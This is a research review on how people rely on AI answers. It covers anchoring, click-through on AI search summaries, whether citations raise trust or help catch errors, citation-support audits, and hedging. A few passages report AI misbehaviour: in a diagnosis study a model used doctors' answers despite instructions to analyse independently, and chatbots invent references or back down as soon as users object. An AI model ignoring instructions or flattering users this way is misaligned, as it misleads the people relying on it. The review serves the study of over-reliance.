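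Schroeder and colleagues found no gain in speed. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. In the second part of Choi and colleagues' study, the four experts assigned topics to long interview transcripts and worked much faster with suggestions, covering 225 words a minute instead of 96, an increase of 133.5%. They also agreed with the model more, choosing 71% of its labels when they could see them and 44% when they couldn't. Suggestions may save more time on long documents, but four experts are too few to be sure.

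Some groups of annotators follow a model less readily. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the suggested labels and seemed less likely to accept the model's errors. Attitudes may explain some of the variation, since Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall.

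### Does it help to think first?

If anchoring causes the trouble, people should do better when they form a view before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. One group consulted the AI from the start of each case, while the other worked alone first and then used the AI for a second opinion. The AI-first group scored 85% and the second-opinion group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors working without AI. The overall difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

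The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so relying on it usually helped. With a less reliable model, the result could have been the opposite. The second opinion may also have been less independent than the researchers intended. Doctors in that group pasted in their own answers with the case, and the transcripts suggested that the AI used those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently first.

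The time available also matters. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write an essay recommending a decision on a local issue, using a set of documents that varied in reliability. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and the researchers controlled when they could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The table shows the average essay scores, which depended mainly on the number of valid arguments.

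| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes tended to do better if they began alone. The overall reversal was statistically significant, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not. People who had the chatbot for the full 30 minutes remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. Getting the chatbot late did not raise essay scores above those of people who worked alone, but it made arguments less one-sided. Participants had to ask the chatbot for help, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about text that appears by default. It suggests that showing a summary first may suit someone in a hurry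 better than someone with time to read the sources.

An AI's answer can still help people catch mistakes if they see it after giving their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what people's words reveal about them, annotators made their own judgements before seeing the model's. The model caught clues they had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. A chatbot could enforce the same order by making users draft an answer before it replies. Chen and Gero (2026) tested this design, among others, in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, and found that it took users more time and effort.

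## How often do people check what an AI tells them?

Someone who sees an AI's answer first can still catch its mistakes by comparing it with another source. People say they do this often. Records of their behaviour show much less checking, although each kind of record misses some of it.

### Clicks on search summaries

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear on many results pages without the user asking, with links to some of their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced a summary. The table shows what people did straight after visiting a results page.

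| Next action | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked another search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

After most of the other visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't listed on the page.

The 1% may be slightly too low because Pew's researchers counted only the first three links in each summary. They also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some summaries may have differed from those people saw in March.

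Google objected to what it called "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. It also said it had not observed significant drops in total web traffic. Pew stood by its findings and told the BBC that they broadly matched independent studies by web analytics firms, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. Total traffic matters to publishers, but it is a poor measure of how often people check summaries. If people searched more, total clicks could hold steady while the share of summaries that anyone checked fell.

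A more serious problem is that summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who wants a single fact may leave quickly whether or not an AI supplied it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences persisted after they adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. But the link between summaries and ending the session was much weaker for searches phrased as questions, and they make no claim about causes.

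A randomised experiment provides better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US who installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid every Overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

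In the revised results reported by PPC Land, people who saw an Overview clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for people whose Overviews were hidden. They clicked on no outside website in 73% of these searches, compared with 54% for the group with hidden Overviews. The two groups behaved alike on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, as one would expect if the summaries caused the difference. The comparison comes close to testing a default, because Google shows Overviews to people who haven't requested them, but the extension didn't let people choose for themselves.

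In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that people spent about as long on the sites they visited, and left them quickly about as often, whether or not they saw Overviews. This suggests that the lost clicks weren't idle. Citations in Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. People rated their search experience the same with and without Overviews.

### What a missing click does and doesn't show

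A missing click shows that the user did not open the source from that page at that moment. Opening the source is usually the only way to check whether it supports the summary, so a click rate of 1% suggests that people rarely do this. Even if every click in Pew's data had been an attempt to verify something, people would have gone directly to a listed page in only about 9% of visits with a summary.

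Not clicking a link doesn't show that the user accepted the answer. They may have already known it, compared it with the text under the other results, searched again, dismissed it, or been too uninterested to form a view. Pew measured neither the accuracy of the summaries nor what people believed afterwards, so its figures can't be used to estimate over-reliance. It is likewise unknown whether the people who clicked less in Agarwal and Sen's experiment ended up with more false beliefs.

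Clicking a link doesn't prove that a reader checked the answer either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in late 2024. Some readers saw only the usual results, while others saw them below an AI answer that cited up to five Post articles. With the AI answer, clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, while clicks on cited articles rose by 14 points and follow-up searches without an article click rose by 11.

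At least 14% of searches with an AI answer therefore led to a cited source, far more than the 1% in Pew's panel. But people usually visit a newspaper's website to read articles, so many probably clicked out of interest in the story. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click for detail, to verify a claim or to fill a gap in the answer. About 21% of searches in both groups ended the visit, so AI answers don't always make people leave sooner.

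### What people say about clicking

People report clicking links in AI search answers much more often than Pew recorded. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen these answers said they always or often click the links, and another 37% said they sometimes do. Even if the first group clicked in only one answer in ten and everyone else never clicked, the overall rate would be about 3%, three times Pew's figure, assuming both groups saw equally many answers. The survey covered several countries and Pew's panel only one, so the results aren't fully comparable, but people probably overestimate how often they click.

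The figures also depend on how researchers ask the question. The Decoder reports that 4% of respondents across 27 markets in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey said they always or often click from AI chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. That 4% is a share of all respondents, including any who never use chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

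### References in chatbots

People also seem to make little use of the references that chatbots provide. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and judge their accuracy. The researchers didn't mention the references. The rates at which students hovered over references and clicked on them were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references.

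Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and the students had nothing to lose if they misjudged an answer. They might also have been able to answer some of the questions themselves, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. But the instruction to judge accuracy should have made them check more than people normally do. The researchers did not report how many wrong answers the students accepted, so the high satisfaction scores do not measure over-reliance.

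### Questions and objections in conversation

Users can also check an answer by questioning the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the messages that users sent next. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats that people had shared through links and one of chats that people had agreed to give to researchers. A language model labelled a user's message as checking if it asked something like "What is your source?", as challenging if it proposed a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on.

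Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 cases where their reply engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation. This is far higher than the click rates, partly because the study left out answers that received no reply. Someone who read a wrong answer, believed it and closed the window would not appear in the data. People may also be more likely to share a chat in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake.

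The records miss some checks, because a user who looked up the answer elsewhere, found it correct and carried on would count as accepting it. Some of the recorded checks are weak, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system that made the claim. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels the model gave for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed.

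Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). The average of 28.7% therefore doesn't mean that a typical user questions about one answer in four.

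Developers can see many more conversations than outside researchers can. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used its own models to classify 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, but they refined their requests or built on earlier answers in 85.7%.

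Anthropic's figures are lower than Biswas and Lin's, even though Anthropic counted whole conversations, which offer several chances to question an answer, and Biswas and Lin counted individual replies. This is probably in part because Anthropic used narrower categories. It recorded fact-checking separately from other ways of evaluating an answer, whereas Biswas and Lin's figure includes any correction or objection.

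Anthropic also compared conversations in which Claude produced something such as code, a document or an interactive tool with those in which it didn't.

| What users did | Claude produced code, a document or similar | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

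Users gave more instructions but questioned the results less. Polished work may look as if it needs no checking, which would fit the evidence that people tend to edit a finished draft rather than think afresh. Anthropic also suggests that users may have checked the results by running the code or showing the document to a colleague, and that factual accuracy matters less when someone is designing a screen layout. The figures can't show which of these explanations apply.

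### Do people who trust AI check less?

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly frequent chatbot users. About 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and 37% agreed with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers." The survey found no detectable relationship between respondents' ratings of the two statements (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17).

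This is good evidence against a strong relationship in this group, but a weak one remains possible. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. The survey measured each attitude or habit with a single question, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. The respondents came from online technology communities, and most were students, so they may have had more practice at checking than other users.

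The survey compares two self-reports and doesn't measure what people did. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, which recorded behaviour, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Both results could be true, since some people may trust a chatbot because they check it and usually find it right. People may also mean different things by "double-check", from rereading an answer for a few seconds to finding an independent source, which can take much longer.

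### What prompts a check

People say they check more when the stakes are higher. According to the Reuters Institute, many verify AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers, and only 37% creative ideas. Higher stakes may also explain the greater scrutiny of technical help in Biswas and Lin's data, but users can also discover technical errors without deliberately checking, such as when a program crashes because the chatbot's advice was wrong.

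Higher stakes may do little to help users who can't tell which answers to doubt. An accuracy bonus didn't help in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Payments seemed to help Shaw and Nave's participants, but those participants also got feedback on each answer.

Suspicion can also prompt a check, usually after the user notices something odd. Pyae's respondents mentioned mistakes in mathematics, invented references and chatbots that apologised and backed down as soon as the user objected. One described a chatbot that confidently gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Users can spot these errors without help, so suspicion protects them less against plausible mistakes in unfamiliar subjects. The chatbot's wording seems to make little difference in everyday use. Biswas and Lin found that users were only about 10% more likely to check an answer, relative to accepting it,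 when it contained hedging language.

People can check answers out of habit, even when they notice nothing wrong. One of Pyae's respondents usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but added, "I always check the response." The conversation records are consistent with such habits. Users checked 21.9% of the time after checking the previous answer, compared with 8.2% after accepting it. Most of that difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, which suggests that some conversations contain more checking throughout. This could be because some users are more cautious, or because the chatbot often makes mistakes on some topics.

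Effort also affects how often people check, and it is the cause that designers can change most directly. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, perhaps because a preview is quicker to read than a web page. On a phone, Google may not display an Overview's sources until the user taps "Show more", as Chapekis and colleagues note. In Biswas and Lin's data, 31.9% of the chatbots' answers seemed to appeal to research, experts or other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The records may have lost some links that users could see. Where there was no link, a user who wanted to check had to find the source first. A visible link removes that step, but the user still has to read the source. Biswas and Lin also cite research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

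## Do citations help people spot wrong answers?

Citations can help people spot wrong answers if they open the source and check whether it supports the answer. But people open few of the sources that AI products cite, and they may take an unopened link as a sign that the answer is sound, which makes both right and wrong answers more convincing. Showing citations by default could therefore increase over-reliance.

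Experiments have found that citations tend to raise people's trust in an answer, sometimes even when the citations are faulty. But they have also found that accurate and relevant sources can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers.

### How much do citations raise trust?

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report an experiment with 4,927 US adults. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime and how often adults need vaccines. The wording of the answers was the same in every group.

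One group saw the answers presented as ordinary search results, and another saw them labelled as AI output. Four more groups saw the AI version with one added feature: clickable references, coloured highlighting, a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from those for the plain AI answer.

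| What participants saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Same text as ordinary search results | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with other users' feedback | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer with an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

References raised both ratings slightly, with trust increasing by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The reported significance level (p < 0.001) overstates the evidence for the increase in trust, because that analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, differences this large appeared in about 3% of the reshuffles for trust and 4% for sharing.

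For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also tested a second version of the answer, with one reference replaced by a broken link or an irrelevant page. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for these versions and willingness to share 0.01 points lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid or invented. However, they changed only one reference per answer and left the text alone, so participants who noticed a bad link could still reasonably have believed the answer.

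Two of Google's original answers contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. References significantly increased trust in this answer, which is a clearer sign of harm than the result of the test with replaced links. References had no significant effect on trust in the answer about vaccines, which gave too narrow an age range for a booster.

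The highlighting marked statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if Li and Aral had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Orange-only answers scored 0.34 points lower on trust and 0.49 points lower on willingness to share than answers with both colours, so they probably account for much of the overall drop. Some of that drop may have been justified, since the orange statements were in dispute.

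Participants with references spent about six seconds longer per question, but the difference faded after the first three questions. They received a flat $2.40, so they earned nothing extra for finding a bad link. The experiment measured attitudes and intentions rather than whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test of bad citations. In the study, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants saw citations to relevant pages that Google had returned for the answer, while others saw citations to pages chosen at random from those found for other people's questions.

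People trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but when they directly compare random citations with none, they include only cited answers whose citations people had checked. Random citations did not raise trust in those answers, which had an average rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations.

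Citations appeared as numbers, and participants could hover over them to see the web address. They did this for 9.8% of the answers with citations, and 42% of participants did it at least once. Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduced trust, because they may have checked answers they already doubted.

Random citations lowered trust even though people checked so few of them. One possible reason is that participants in the random group saw irrelevant citations throughout, so a single glance could have made them suspicious of later answers. Li and Aral's participants, by contrast, saw mostly valid references with an occasional faulty one. When a product's citations are usually good, users may therefore overlook the bad ones.

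### Do sources reduce the acceptance of wrong answers?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong.

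Theta's basic answers were one sentence long. Some also had an explanation, three sources, or both, and each participant saw every combination. The sources were real and relevant, and mostly seemed accurate. Participants could open the sources, but Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| Theta's answer came with | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
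|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so participants who answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong had accepted Theta's answer. Adding sources to the one-sentence answers reduced the over-reliance rate from 78.2% to 68.2% and the under-reliance rate from 32.8% to 26.6%. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong.

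Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so comparing only the answers that had an explanation gives a better estimate of the effect of adding sources to a typical chatbot's answer. For these, sources reduced over-reliance, the share of wrong answers people accepted, from 82.8% to 76.9%, a drop of about six percentage points rather than ten.

Removing the explanation but keeping the sources reduced over-reliance further, but it also led people to reject more right answers. Which version is better depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table held, the two versions would lead to equal accuracy if the model were right about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and about 69% with sources alone. In practice the rates might change, because people may check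 less when a model is usually right.

The over-reliance rates also reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When Theta gave no sources or explanations, participants accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones, apparently because the wrong ones sounded more plausible. People would probably catch more mistakes on subjects they know.

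### How much does opening a source help?

Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had them. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants were correct 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% if they had no sources.

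Participants chose whether to open a source, so more careful people may account for some of the 12.8-point difference. Participants also spent longer on a question when they opened a source, at 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show why. They may have skimmed a long page without finding the relevant fact, or opened one of the three sources when another would have helped more.

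Everyday users open sources much less often. In Pew's data on Google searches, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. Even if opening a source produced the full 12.8-point improvement, a 1% click rate would keep people from accepting about one wrong answer in 800. For this kind of checking to make much difference, a product that shows links by default would also have to get people to read the sources.

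Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT in a smaller study in June 2024. At first, participants rarely asked for sources, and ChatGPT provided them in only 17 of 48 tasks. Participants then saw example prompts, some of which asked for sources, and repeated the tasks. This time, ChatGPT provided sources in 30. This suggests that people who would use sources may not think to ask for them, which is a reason to provide them by default.

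In that study, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant realised this only after checking the sources. When ChatGPT provided sources, participants opened them 63.8% of the time. This was far more often than in the online experiment, perhaps because a researcher was watching and had asked them to think aloud.

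### Contradictions in the explanation

People can sometimes spot a mistake without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't.

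The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study occurred naturally in the answers to three questions rather than being assigned at random, and those questions may simply have been easier. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, most people still missed or ignored them. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to highlight contradictions for the user. This would work only for errors that produce a contradiction, and nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were consistent.

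### Why do the experiments seem to disagree?

Li and Aral's results suggest that citations make people too trusting, while Kim and colleagues' results suggest that citations help people reject mistakes. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mostly about public policy | Participants' own | Facts with one right answer |
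| Citations | Valid, or with one replaced | All relevant or all random | Real and relevant |
| How people could check | Click a link | Hover to see the address | Click a link |
| Main outcome | Trust and willingness to share | Trust | Accepting Theta's answer and being correct |
| Payment | Flat | Flat | Flat |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different outcomes. Kim and colleagues found both patterns in the same people. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4. But participants accepted fewer of the wrong answers. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing.

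The tasks differed too. Kim and colleagues told participants to find the right answer and allowed them no outside information except the links. Li and Aral asked participants for their opinions of answers about contested subjects, which a quick look at one page often can't settle. Payment for accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference, since none of the three experiments offered it.

The quality of the sources probably matters too. Kim and colleagues tested only good sources, and they warn that broken or worthless links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. The other two experiments, by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, tested bad citations but didn't measure whether they led people to accept wrong answers, so none of the three shows how much over-reliance bad citations cause.

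Kim and colleagues' participants also saw some answers with sources and others without, which made missing sources noticeable. Afterwards, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it provided no sources. People using a product that cites something in every answer would never get this warning. The experiment therefore shows the effect of sources on individual answers, but not the effect of a product showing them every time.

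### How often do citations support the answer?

Opening a source helps only if the source is a good guide to whether the answer is right. Invented sources now seem to be a small part of the problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1–2% of the citations in chatbots' answers were invented.

Citations to real pages that don't support the claim are more common. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes a 2026 audit that classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. An earlier audit, cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), found that only 51.5% of cited statements were fully supported. The two figures don't measure how much citations have improved, because "insufficiently supported" and "not fully supported" are different standards.

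Results can also differ greatly depending on whether a study counts individual statements or whole answers. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, cite research in which 30–50% of individual statements in medical answers may have lacked adequate support. *Verified Misguidance* cites a finding that up to 90% of medical responses lacked full support. These figures are compatible. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, about 88% of six-statement answers would contain at least one unsupported statement.

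Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether chatbots that cite sources more often are more accurate. For 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories in six languages, with 2,100 questions in total. They told the chatbots to cite any sources they used.

| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
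| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, not statistically significant (p = 0.54). With only six chatbots, the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Still, a high citation rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the table, GPT-5 cited sources more often than Gemini 3 Pro but made more than twice as many mistakes. The comparison is between chatbots, so it doesn't show whether a given chatbot's answers are more accurate when they include a citation.

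Even a careful check of the source would miss some mistakes. In 32.7% of the errors, the chatbot had answered from a page on the right subject that gave different details. One question, based on a BBC Hindi article, asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The article put it at 7%, but the chatbots found English-language sources that put it at 10–12%. A user who opened such a source would probably find that it matched the chatbot's answer, and might become more confident in the wrong answer.

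People may also mistake repetition for independent confirmation. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool flagged about 16% of the chatbots' cited sources as AI-generated. The tool may have misclassified some pages, and an AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong. But if one AI system wrote the page and another relied on it, the user may learn little from the citation about whether anyone checked the claim.

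Web search can still help people who never open a source by making the answer more accurate. When Suzgun and colleagues switched search off, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. A company deciding whether to turn on search by default should therefore consider this benefit separately from the effect of showing citations.

### Would it help to show the passage instead of a link?

With a bare link, users have to open the page, find the relevant part and compare it with the answer. Products could save them some of this work by showing the relevant passage beside the claim. In July 2025, seven of the nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania examined responded when users hovered over a reference, usually by showing more information about the source. But a title or web address alone doesn't show whether the page supports the claim.

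Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people and showed them several alternative ways to present sources. In one design, clicking a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the source and a link to the full page. In another, users clicked highlighted text in the answer to see the excerpts. A third had a button labelled "Researched" that listed the sources without taking users out of the conversation. Participants thought sources were important but mentioned the effort of checking them. These designs might reduce that effort.

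Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people that compared several ways of indicating sources or confidence. The indicators had small effects on how people perceived an answer, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The indicators could still be useful, since people usually have to decide whether to use an answer before they know if it is right. But the experiment measured perceptions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it can't show whether the indicators led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

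Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a more detailed design for questions about scientific papers. Their system divides the AI's answer and the papers into separate claims, then matches the answer's claims to evidence in the papers. It marks claims it finds no support for and lists relevant claims the answer left out, which a normal citation wouldn't reveal.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit AI-written text, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations. The researchers trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail but relied on the AI's text about as much, as measured by how many characters they changed. That count doesn't show whether they corrected the mistakes, since fixing a crucial number may take one keystroke, hundreds fewer than rewriting a sound paragraph.

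Participants liked the idea of seeing the evidence, but the extra information cluttered the screen, and they had limited time. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept the AI's text to avoid a mentally demanding task. Showing the source passage beside the answer may work better for simpler checks, such as whether a witness's name appears in a transcript. Judging whether a paragraph fairly represents several scientific papers takes much more work, even with all the evidence on the screen.

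## Does it help when a model says it is unsure?

Opening a source takes time, so users would benefit from knowing which answers to doubt. A model can signal doubt by hedging ("I'm not sure, but…") or by abstaining, which means declining to answer because it isn't sure enough. Developers can train a model to do either by default.

A hedge helps someone reject a wrong answer only if three conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The model must have usable information about how reliable the answer is, its wording must reflect that information faithfully, and the user must read the wording as intended.

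### Where the chain can break

Researchers can estimate how sure a model is by asking it the same question many times and checking whether the answers agree. Giving the same year every time suggests more confidence than giving five different years. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, collected 20 extra answers to each question and defined confidence as the share that didn't contradict the original answer. However, a model can repeat the same mistake all 20 times, and a hedge based on this measure wouldn't warn the user about it.

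Yona and colleagues also rated how decisive each answer sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this with the model's confidence. If half of the extra answers contradict the original, confidence is 0.5. A flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, which leaves a gap of 0.5. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" would score much closer to 0.5. Unnecessary hedging also creates a gap, so a model can't get a good score by hedging everything.

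Researchers tested five models from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families on factual questions. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, even when they gave different answers to the same question. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on how well their wording matched their confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to confidence. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to only 0.70, because they hedged on some answers they were confident in and stated some uncertain ones without hedging.

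Even a faithful hedge can fail if the user misreads it. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had people play a trivia game in which they saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I believe it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied less on a moderately confident phrase if the system usually sounded certain than if it usually sounded doubtful. They also relied on the same phrases more for calculations than for subjects such as law. Adding "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about three percentage points, although the phrase has nothing to do with accuracy. A developer therefore can't control how users interpret "I believe" just by matching it to a probability. Numerical probabilities are less ambiguous, but people often misinterpret those too.

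### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom later ran the "Theta" study of sources, conducted one of the first large experiments on hedging in chatbot-style answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, they gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Half of these answers were wrong.

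One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

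| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but" | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

As in the Theta study, being wrong when the AI was wrong counts as over-reliance. First-person hedges reduced the over-reliance rate from 67.0% to 52.2% without raising the under-reliance rate (11.5% to 9.8%). Impersonal hedges reduced over-reliance to 59.9%. The overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones. Kim and colleagues did not plan the separate analysis of right and wrong answers in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

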